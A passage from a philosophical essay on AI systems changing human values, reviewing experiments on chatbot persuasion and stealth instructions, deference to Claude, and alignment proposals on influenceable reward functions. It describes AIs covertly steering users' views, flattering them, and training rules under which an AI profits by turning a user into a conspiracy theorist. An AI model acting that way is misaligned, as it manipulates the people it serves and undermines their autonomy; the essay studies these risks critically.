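Kantians can adopt it, since they think people are entitled to take part as equals, apart from any value this has for collecting information. O'Neill can say that no group can consistently adopt a principle of owning some of its members, because owning people destroys their agency, and it makes no difference that they signed a contract or that their grandchildren are happy. Korsgaard can say that the slaves undervalue their own humanity. If either argument works, the return was a decline even if everyone in the country calls it progress. A realist can also call it a decline, without either argument, but she still has to explain how she knows.

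Many changes in values don't take away anyone's standing. For example, a country can start or stop believing that children should nurse their parents themselves, and everyone can still speak, refuse and be heard. A Kantian has only the same tests as a Humean for judging whether such a change is progress.

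## What is known about AI systems changing people's values

If AI systems changed a country's views about caring for parents, the change might be hard to notice because nobody would have to seize power or silence anyone. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether these systems affect what people value, and most of their evidence concerns single conversations or opinions on single issues.

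### How steady moral judgements are without persuasion

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they drank before falling ill. Sessions had 60 pairs, and the same six pairs appeared twice in each. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, answers to a repeated pair changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. Changes were least common when nearly every consideration favoured one patient, and most common when some favoured each.

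Some participants also relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. A record of their choices can't show which, so it can't show whether someone stably endorses a value either. On the hardest questions, people may have no settled value for an AI system to displace.

### Two experiments on short conversations

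In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to push the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it a third time two weeks later.

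Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this result covers only 26 people because the others hadn't given any low ratings. Ratings hardly changed after the harmless chats. Teng and colleagues report immediate shifts of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary). When they compared the persuasive and harmless chats directly, the differences were much smaller, at 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts shifted less consistently.

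The immediate effect looks real, but there is more reason to doubt that it lasted. Someone who gives an unusually high rating today will tend to give a less extreme one next time, because ratings vary by chance. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like persuasion. In the harmless chats, upward and downward drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the high ratings in the harmless condition. These held steady during the session but fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but their results also imply that the gap between the two conditions narrowed.

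The researchers also infer that participants didn't notice the chatbot's aim, because participants found both kinds of chat equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can find a salesman convincing while knowing that he is trying to sell them something.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied a chatbot that wasn't supposed to persuade anyone. In a preregistered experiment, with plans recorded in advance, 200 American adults gave written advice on three real dilemmas. One concerned a better-paid job in a city where the person's partner didn't want to live. After each dilemma, they answered a questionnaire about their values. The score was the importance they gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the importance they gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others.

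For the second dilemma only, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The systems had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed summary of the considerations, also written by AI. The people who had conversations moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than the readers did on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. About a third of the gap closed because the readers also moved towards personal values, and the rest because the people who had conversations moved back. The session typically took less than half an hour.

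### Why one shift lasted and the other didn't

The simplest explanation is that one chatbot was trying to change people's minds and the other wasn't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report some support for this from a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version made people's attitudes more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of this remained three weeks later. This effect is smaller than the ones Teng and colleagues report, but the sample is much larger and both groups discussed the same subject.

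The two experiments on short conversations also measured different things. Teng's participants rated the same acts each time, and a changed rating does not necessarily mean changed values. Suppose the chatbot suggests to a student participant that the teacher with the ruler was exhausted and had no other way to keep order. Two weeks later she may remember this and judge him less harshly, even though she cares about children as much as before. She might also repeat her last rating just because she remembers it.

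Rahman's participants had a new dilemma and new questions each time, so they had less opportunity to repeat themselves. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation temporarily made certain values more prominent. Talking over a job offer may make someone think more about ambition without giving her any new reason to be ambitious, and she thinks about it less when she turns to another problem.

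Even a temporary shift could matter, because people often consult an AI system just when they are about to decide something. A woman who accepts the job while she is thinking mostly about ambition will still be living in the new city long after the effect has worn off. Like the teacher who moved to the island, she may then acquire the values of the people around her. Brief shifts could lead to lasting ones in this way, but no study has followed anyone through such a sequence.

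### Open persuasion and stealth

AI systems are very good at changing people's opinions on a subject once people are discussing it with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers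 at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. In the first experiment, the AI had answered almost instantly, with nearly 300 words at a time. When the researchers limited it to human speed and about 50 words per reply, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

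The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which is closer to open argument than to covert steering. A constructivist who wants people to reflect with full information has little reason to object to this, provided the information is accurate. But people also need the other side's information to judge fairly, and a system instructed to persuade has no reason to supply it.

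People don't have to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most of the time they don't. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

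- One group used a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- One group used the unmodified version.
- One group used the unmodified version and, at the end, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Someone in the middle of the group would move past about one person in a hundred after the stealth persuasion and about fourteen in a hundred after the open conversation. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the stealth persuasion by 1, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

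The comparison is somewhat unfair to stealth, because people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation. The subject also never came up for four in ten people in the stealth group, but allowing for this raises the estimate only to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had given the chatbot more openings later heard its arguments more than twice as often as people whose conversations had given it few, but they were no more persuaded. Compared with users of the unmodified version, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

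This is the best evidence so far that secretly changing a chatbot's instructions does little to public opinion, at least over a couple of months. It is less reassuring about the invented case of the prosperous country, where a firm wants people to feel freer to leave their home towns. Such a firm wouldn't have to wait for users to raise an obscure policy. Abortion came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations on the experimental platform, but everyday questions about money and work came up in 4.5 per cent, and a preference for moving could affect the answers to many of them. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and told it to be restrained. But they point out that outside auditors would have more chances to detect a bias that affected many subjects.

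### Asking an AI system who is right

In some conversations, people invite the influence themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They call a value judgement distorted when it is inauthentic to the person's values. Like Mele's and Christman's standards, this one concerns whether a judgement is the person's own, not whether it is correct.

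A transcript seldom reveals what someone's own values are, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential for distortion. They used four levels:

- None: the AI helps the user to clarify what she values.
- Mild: she occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: she regularly treats it as a judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
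- Severe: she systematically leaves moral judgement to it.

Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 moderate or severe cases, about 0.5 per cent of the sample. Typically, a user described a quarrel and asked "am I wrong?", and Claude called someone in the user's life toxic or manipulative. Users rarely pushed back. The combined rate of this risk and two others, distorted beliefs about reality and distorted actions, was highest, at about 8 per cent, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people would probably ask what they owe their parents.

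The scale measures how far people defer, not whether their values change. A man who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his sister may be told what he already believes. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user expressing regret in the same conversation, and found none for value judgements in this sample. But someone who adopted Claude's view of her marriage and kept it would leave no such sign, so this method can't detect people who stably endorse a value they got from an AI system.

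In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs of actual distortion got a much smaller share than average, probably because the signs often included regret. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and some may really want to defer. Still, the ratings suggest that users often like being told who is right, at least at the time.

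This matters because developers use people's preferences to train later models. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, which scores answers by how highly people are likely to rate them, on 360 invented conversations. Selecting answers by these scores barely changed how often responses encouraged this kind of deference, so the model neither reproduced nor corrected users' apparent preference for such answers.

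### Signs of a feedback loop

Retraining models on their users' conversations might gradually make people's ideas less varied. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for this effect in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how far apart these were in a tree that grouped similar concepts together.

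The variety of such concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4, but rose in those to the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers' stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could examine. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

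Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops. A new version may be better at different tasks and so attract different questions. The concepts in people's messages are also a poor guide to their values, since a student may stop asking about Buddhism just because she has finished her essay.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures reflective endorsement over years. The longest experiment lasted about three months. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one month to the next.

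The researchers also did not ask participants to step back from a changed value and decide whether to keep it. The first stage would be fairly easy to test. Teng and colleagues could have shown participants the chatbot's instructions and asked for the ratings again. They could also have asked whether people now felt alienated from their new ratings, which is roughly Christman's test. Rahman and colleagues did tell participants what the study was about, but only after the last questionnaire. If most people went back to their original answers after learning the truth, their new ones would fail Korsgaard's condition as well. Researchers would still have to ask again in five or ten years if most people kept their new answers.

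Change across a whole public is harder to study than change in individuals. A participant in an experiment goes home to family, coworkers and newspapers that the experiment hasn't influenced, and her friends might talk her out of a small shift in her values. In a public shaped by AI, her friends would have been using similar systems too, and they might reinforce the shift instead. Experiments on isolated individuals can't show how large this effect would be.

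A comparison between groups can also miss a change that occurs in both. Everyone in the experiment by Velez and colleagues used an AI assistant for about twelve weeks, including the people with the unmodified version, so the experiment measured only what the secret instructions added. If using an assistant had itself made people more individualistic, or more willing to hand over the care of their parents, both groups would have changed alike and the comparison would not have shown it.

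## Which values an AI should serve when it can change them

People who build AI systems have to decide in advance whose approval will count as success. Suppose Alice has health problems, and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. A month later she asks it for a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case like this and then makes it harder. The developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating burgers without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request would be horrified. Humean constructivists had a similar difficulty with the teacher who moved to the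 island, but engineers have to resolve it because they must choose what the training process rewards.

### A person whose preferences the AI can change

Most methods of aligning AI with people's preferences use a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing the AI might do. They assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts:

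- the possible states of the world
- the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as her values, beliefs and moods
- the actions open to the AI
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the AI's action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores the AI's actions as the person would score them in that state

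A person in one cognitive state can therefore rate what would happen to her in another. For example, a woman who has never belonged to a sect can say how much she would hate to become a happy member of one.

The main example concerns Bob. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, in which case he stays his ordinary self or goes back to it. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to the conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to the theories. Over two steps, their totals are:

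| What the AI does | Ordinary Bob's total | The conspiracy theorist's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, twice | 20 | −200 |
| One of each | −90 | 0 |
| Shows him theories, twice | −200 | 200 |

The two Bobs rank the options in opposite orders. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

### Eight ways of choosing whose scores count

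To train an AI in such a case, somebody has to choose which scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

| Rule | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she is then | The AI may do best by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock in her first preferences, or make her miserable for their sake |
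| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each step without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that course, and may still change her for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | This often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
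| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | A single objection can block almost anything |

Under the real-time rule, leaving Bob alone for two steps scores 20. Showing him the theories twice scores 0, because ordinary Bob's −100 for the first step cancels the conspiracy theorist's 100 for the second. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that the person can't reverse. An AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing the person if her average long-run reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

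The final-reward rule favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob does the scoring after the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

The initial-reward rule protects Bob only if the developers record his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If they record them afterward, the AI will do best by keeping him one, and by winning him back if he loses interest. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because he may ask for more of the same. Retraining entrenched the new values in the invented country in this way.

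The initial-reward rule doesn't always preserve a person's first preferences, either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Because the rule uses the scores he gave at the start, it requires the AI to get him writing and keep him at it, no matter how much he comes to hate it.

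Carroll and colleagues think that developers already use some of these rules without deliberately choosing them. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows the real-time rule. People who train a chatbot by comparing its finished answers judge them in retrospect. This is closer to the final-reward rule and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. These parallels depend on simplifying assumptions, but they show how a training method can reward influence that nobody asked for.

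ParetoUD is one of two rules that Carroll and colleagues devised. It lets an AI change a person only if every version of that person would accept the result. In Bob's case, the AI may only do nothing, because ordinary Bob rates every other option as worse. The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that nobody would want to be. Suppose a tutoring program could teach a boy to read, but could also make him despise books. The boy who despised books would object to the reading lessons, so the rule would forbid them.

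### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and her AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores it at 100, even for future occasions when she will be tired and won't want it. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the scores and the transitions must give the same answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a case may not determine which choice is right.

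If ordinary Bob's scores understate how much he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give that outcome −100,000. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

Most of us judge the two cases differently because of our opinions of conspiracy theories and exercise. A constructivist can justify part of this difference, because the conspiracy theorist's scores probably depend on false beliefs. Now suppose a son is nursing his father, and the AI can either introduce him to professional carers or leave things as they are. Before the change, he scores the options as ordinary Bob does, and afterwards as the conspiracy theorist does. He may have no false beliefs in either state, and thoughtful people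 disagree about which state is better, so designers have no shared opinion to rely on.

### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that the problem has no solution without further assumptions about which changes count as improvements. They think that AI systems are bound to influence what people want, and that this needn't be bad. In their view ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing, so they propose that an AI should promote a person's well-being within several constraints. One of them, reflective endorsement, is

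*D*(*τ*; *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ *ε*,

where *τ* is everything that happened, *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> is the person's preferences at the end, *D* measures how dissatisfied those preferences make her when she looks back, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This constraint relies on endorsement after the change. Bob the conspiracy theorist would satisfy it, and so would the citizens whom the firm secretly steered towards leaving their home towns.

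The other constraints therefore matter more. One forbids the AI to increase people's factual errors, which should protect Bob. Another limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement, so the firm couldn't get around it by making people glad that they had changed. But it applies equally to improvement and corruption. Helping Alex to leave the Klan would have counted as much against the limit as helping him to join. The designers also have to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor, but it is hard to identify one for a public that has used assistants for twenty years. They acknowledge that such choices are normative, and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect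 addiction or discrimination.

The well-being that the AI is supposed to promote includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfying preferences. These dimensions don't depend on what the person endorses before or after the change, so using them as a standard raises the same problem for constructivists as Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about the opposite danger, that assistants will stop people from changing. In their mathematical model, each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, based on a moving average of the past, and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile the values that best suit social conditions are drifting. In the simplest version, with one user and steady drift, the user ends up behind by

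(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

steps, where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. With the default settings for their simulations (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull she would be only 20 steps behind. She may also go on trusting the assistant, because the two of them agree with each other even though both are out of date.

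The model shows how assistants that are faithful to people's past values could slow moral change without anybody intending it. But this is a loss in the model only because the model includes a set of values that best fit current conditions. In the country that returned to slavery, those might be the values of a contented slave. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical claims, and that resisting a social trend may sometimes be a moral necessity. They use fit as a rough measure of how well people coordinate, so we can't use the model to judge whether a society ought to resist a particular change.

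### Judging the assistant's role or the process of change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that designers stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. An AI system should instead follow the norms appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. An accountant whose client pays too much tax hasn't done the job well, even if the client comes to enjoy it, and we can see this without deciding whether the client's earlier or later preferences should count.

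This approach relies on an agreement among many people, rather than on the user's endorsement before or after the change. It is a good answer to covert steering because people who disagree about what children owe their parents can still agree that an assistant shouldn't secretly push its users either way. It is less helpful when assistants change people's values by open argument, which most people would probably allow. Like a user's endorsement, the agreement also depends on when it is made. Twenty years later, the public might think that a good assistant manages its user without bothering her with the details.

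*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the idea of roles and norms to companies and institutions. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, this approach replaces bare preferences with "thick" descriptions of norms, roles and obligations, and requires the technical, organisational and institutional levels to be consistent and accountable to one another through justifications. A thick description could record that a daughter nurses her father out of loyalty, and not because the local home is full. An assistant that knew this would be less likely to treat a vacancy at the home as good news. The standard is justification rather than endorsement at either date, but people still have to judge the justifications by the values they hold at the time. Kanwal and Tran also criticise the proposal for describing coherence without providing a way to produce it.

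Franklin and colleagues would judge the process of change by people's preferences about how their preferences change. Suppose ordinary Bob objects to anyone changing his opinions behind his back. Bob the conspiracy theorist may well object too, perhaps more strongly. The two Bobs could then agree that the AI treated him badly, although they disagree about the theories. Carroll and colleagues concede that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, and think that reward functions that could do so might help to capture which influence is legitimate.

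The proposal works best when a person's preferences about change stay the same. If they don't, designers again have to choose between her endorsement before the change and her endorsement after it. They could use her earlier preferences about change, but those may be mistaken too, for example if a sect taught her to fear any outside influence. Franklin and colleagues point out that even the usual conditions for ideal reflection, such as calm and full information, express preferences about which preferences to trust. If that is right, an AI that changed those preferences would also change what counts as reflecting well, and R would no longer be a fixed test.

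Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) also looks at the process, tying the legitimacy of a change to whether the person can determine its course herself, including by correcting or reversing it. This standard doesn't depend on whether she endorses her old values or her new ones. A student who takes a music course to learn to love opera can stop going if she doesn't like how it is changing her. Bob couldn't stop his change because he didn't know it was happening. The standard seems right for deciding what an AI may do to people but, as with Mele's condition, a constructivist can't easily use it to decide which values are correct.

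### Whether designers can leave metaethics aside

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that disputes about whether objective values exist have "limited significance" for designers. The argument is:

1. In practice, designers can align an AI only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself.
2. If objective values exist and people's beliefs reliably reflect them, that is a good reason to use those beliefs.
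3. If objective values don't exist, shared moral beliefs still help people to cooperate and live together.
4. So it can make sense to align AI with people's beliefs about value in either case.

Gabriel adds that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. He therefore wants designers to look for fair principles that people with different moral views could each endorse for their own reasons. Designers might start from common ground such as human rights, adapt Rawls's original position to AI, or combine people's views through voting and discussion.

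This is persuasive as long as the AI leaves people's beliefs roughly unchanged. But if using the AI changes those beliefs, designers have to decide whether to follow the earlier or the later ones, and metaethics affects that decision. A realist can use a debunking argument against a consensus the AI helped produce, but Street can't if the new beliefs survive scrutiny. Gabriel also says that a real consensus must be stable, so that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. An AI that shapes what people endorse could make almost any principle pass that test.

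Gabriel, however, requires more than endorsement. He warns that preferences are a poor guide because people adapt to deprivation, and he refuses to accept just any conception of justice that a society agrees on. He also starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and wants to prevent some of them from imposing their values on others. A firm that secretly shapes the beliefs its assistants are supposed to follow is imposing its values on others, so realists and constructivists can both condemn it without settling their dispute.

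One could extend the original position by supposing that the people choosing the principles also don't know whether they live before or after the AI has changed their society. They would probably insist that its influence be open and reversible. If it were, they might let the AI follow the later beliefs, reasoning that people have a right to live by the values they now hold. That would give designers the guidance Gabriel set out to provide, but it wouldn't show that the later beliefs were correct.

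Anthropic faces a version of this problem with its own models. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have and is used in training. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. This treats endorsement as evidence that values are correct rather than as what makes them correct.

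The constitution also says that Anthropic wants to know where Claude disagrees. This makes sense, because we would expect a model to agree with the values it was trained to hold whether or not they were good, while its disagreement is harder to explain by its training. Similarly, if a country's assistants had favoured moving away from one's parents for twenty years, we would learn more from questioning the citizens who had used them throughout and still thought they should live near their parents than from questioning the many who had come to agree with the assistants.
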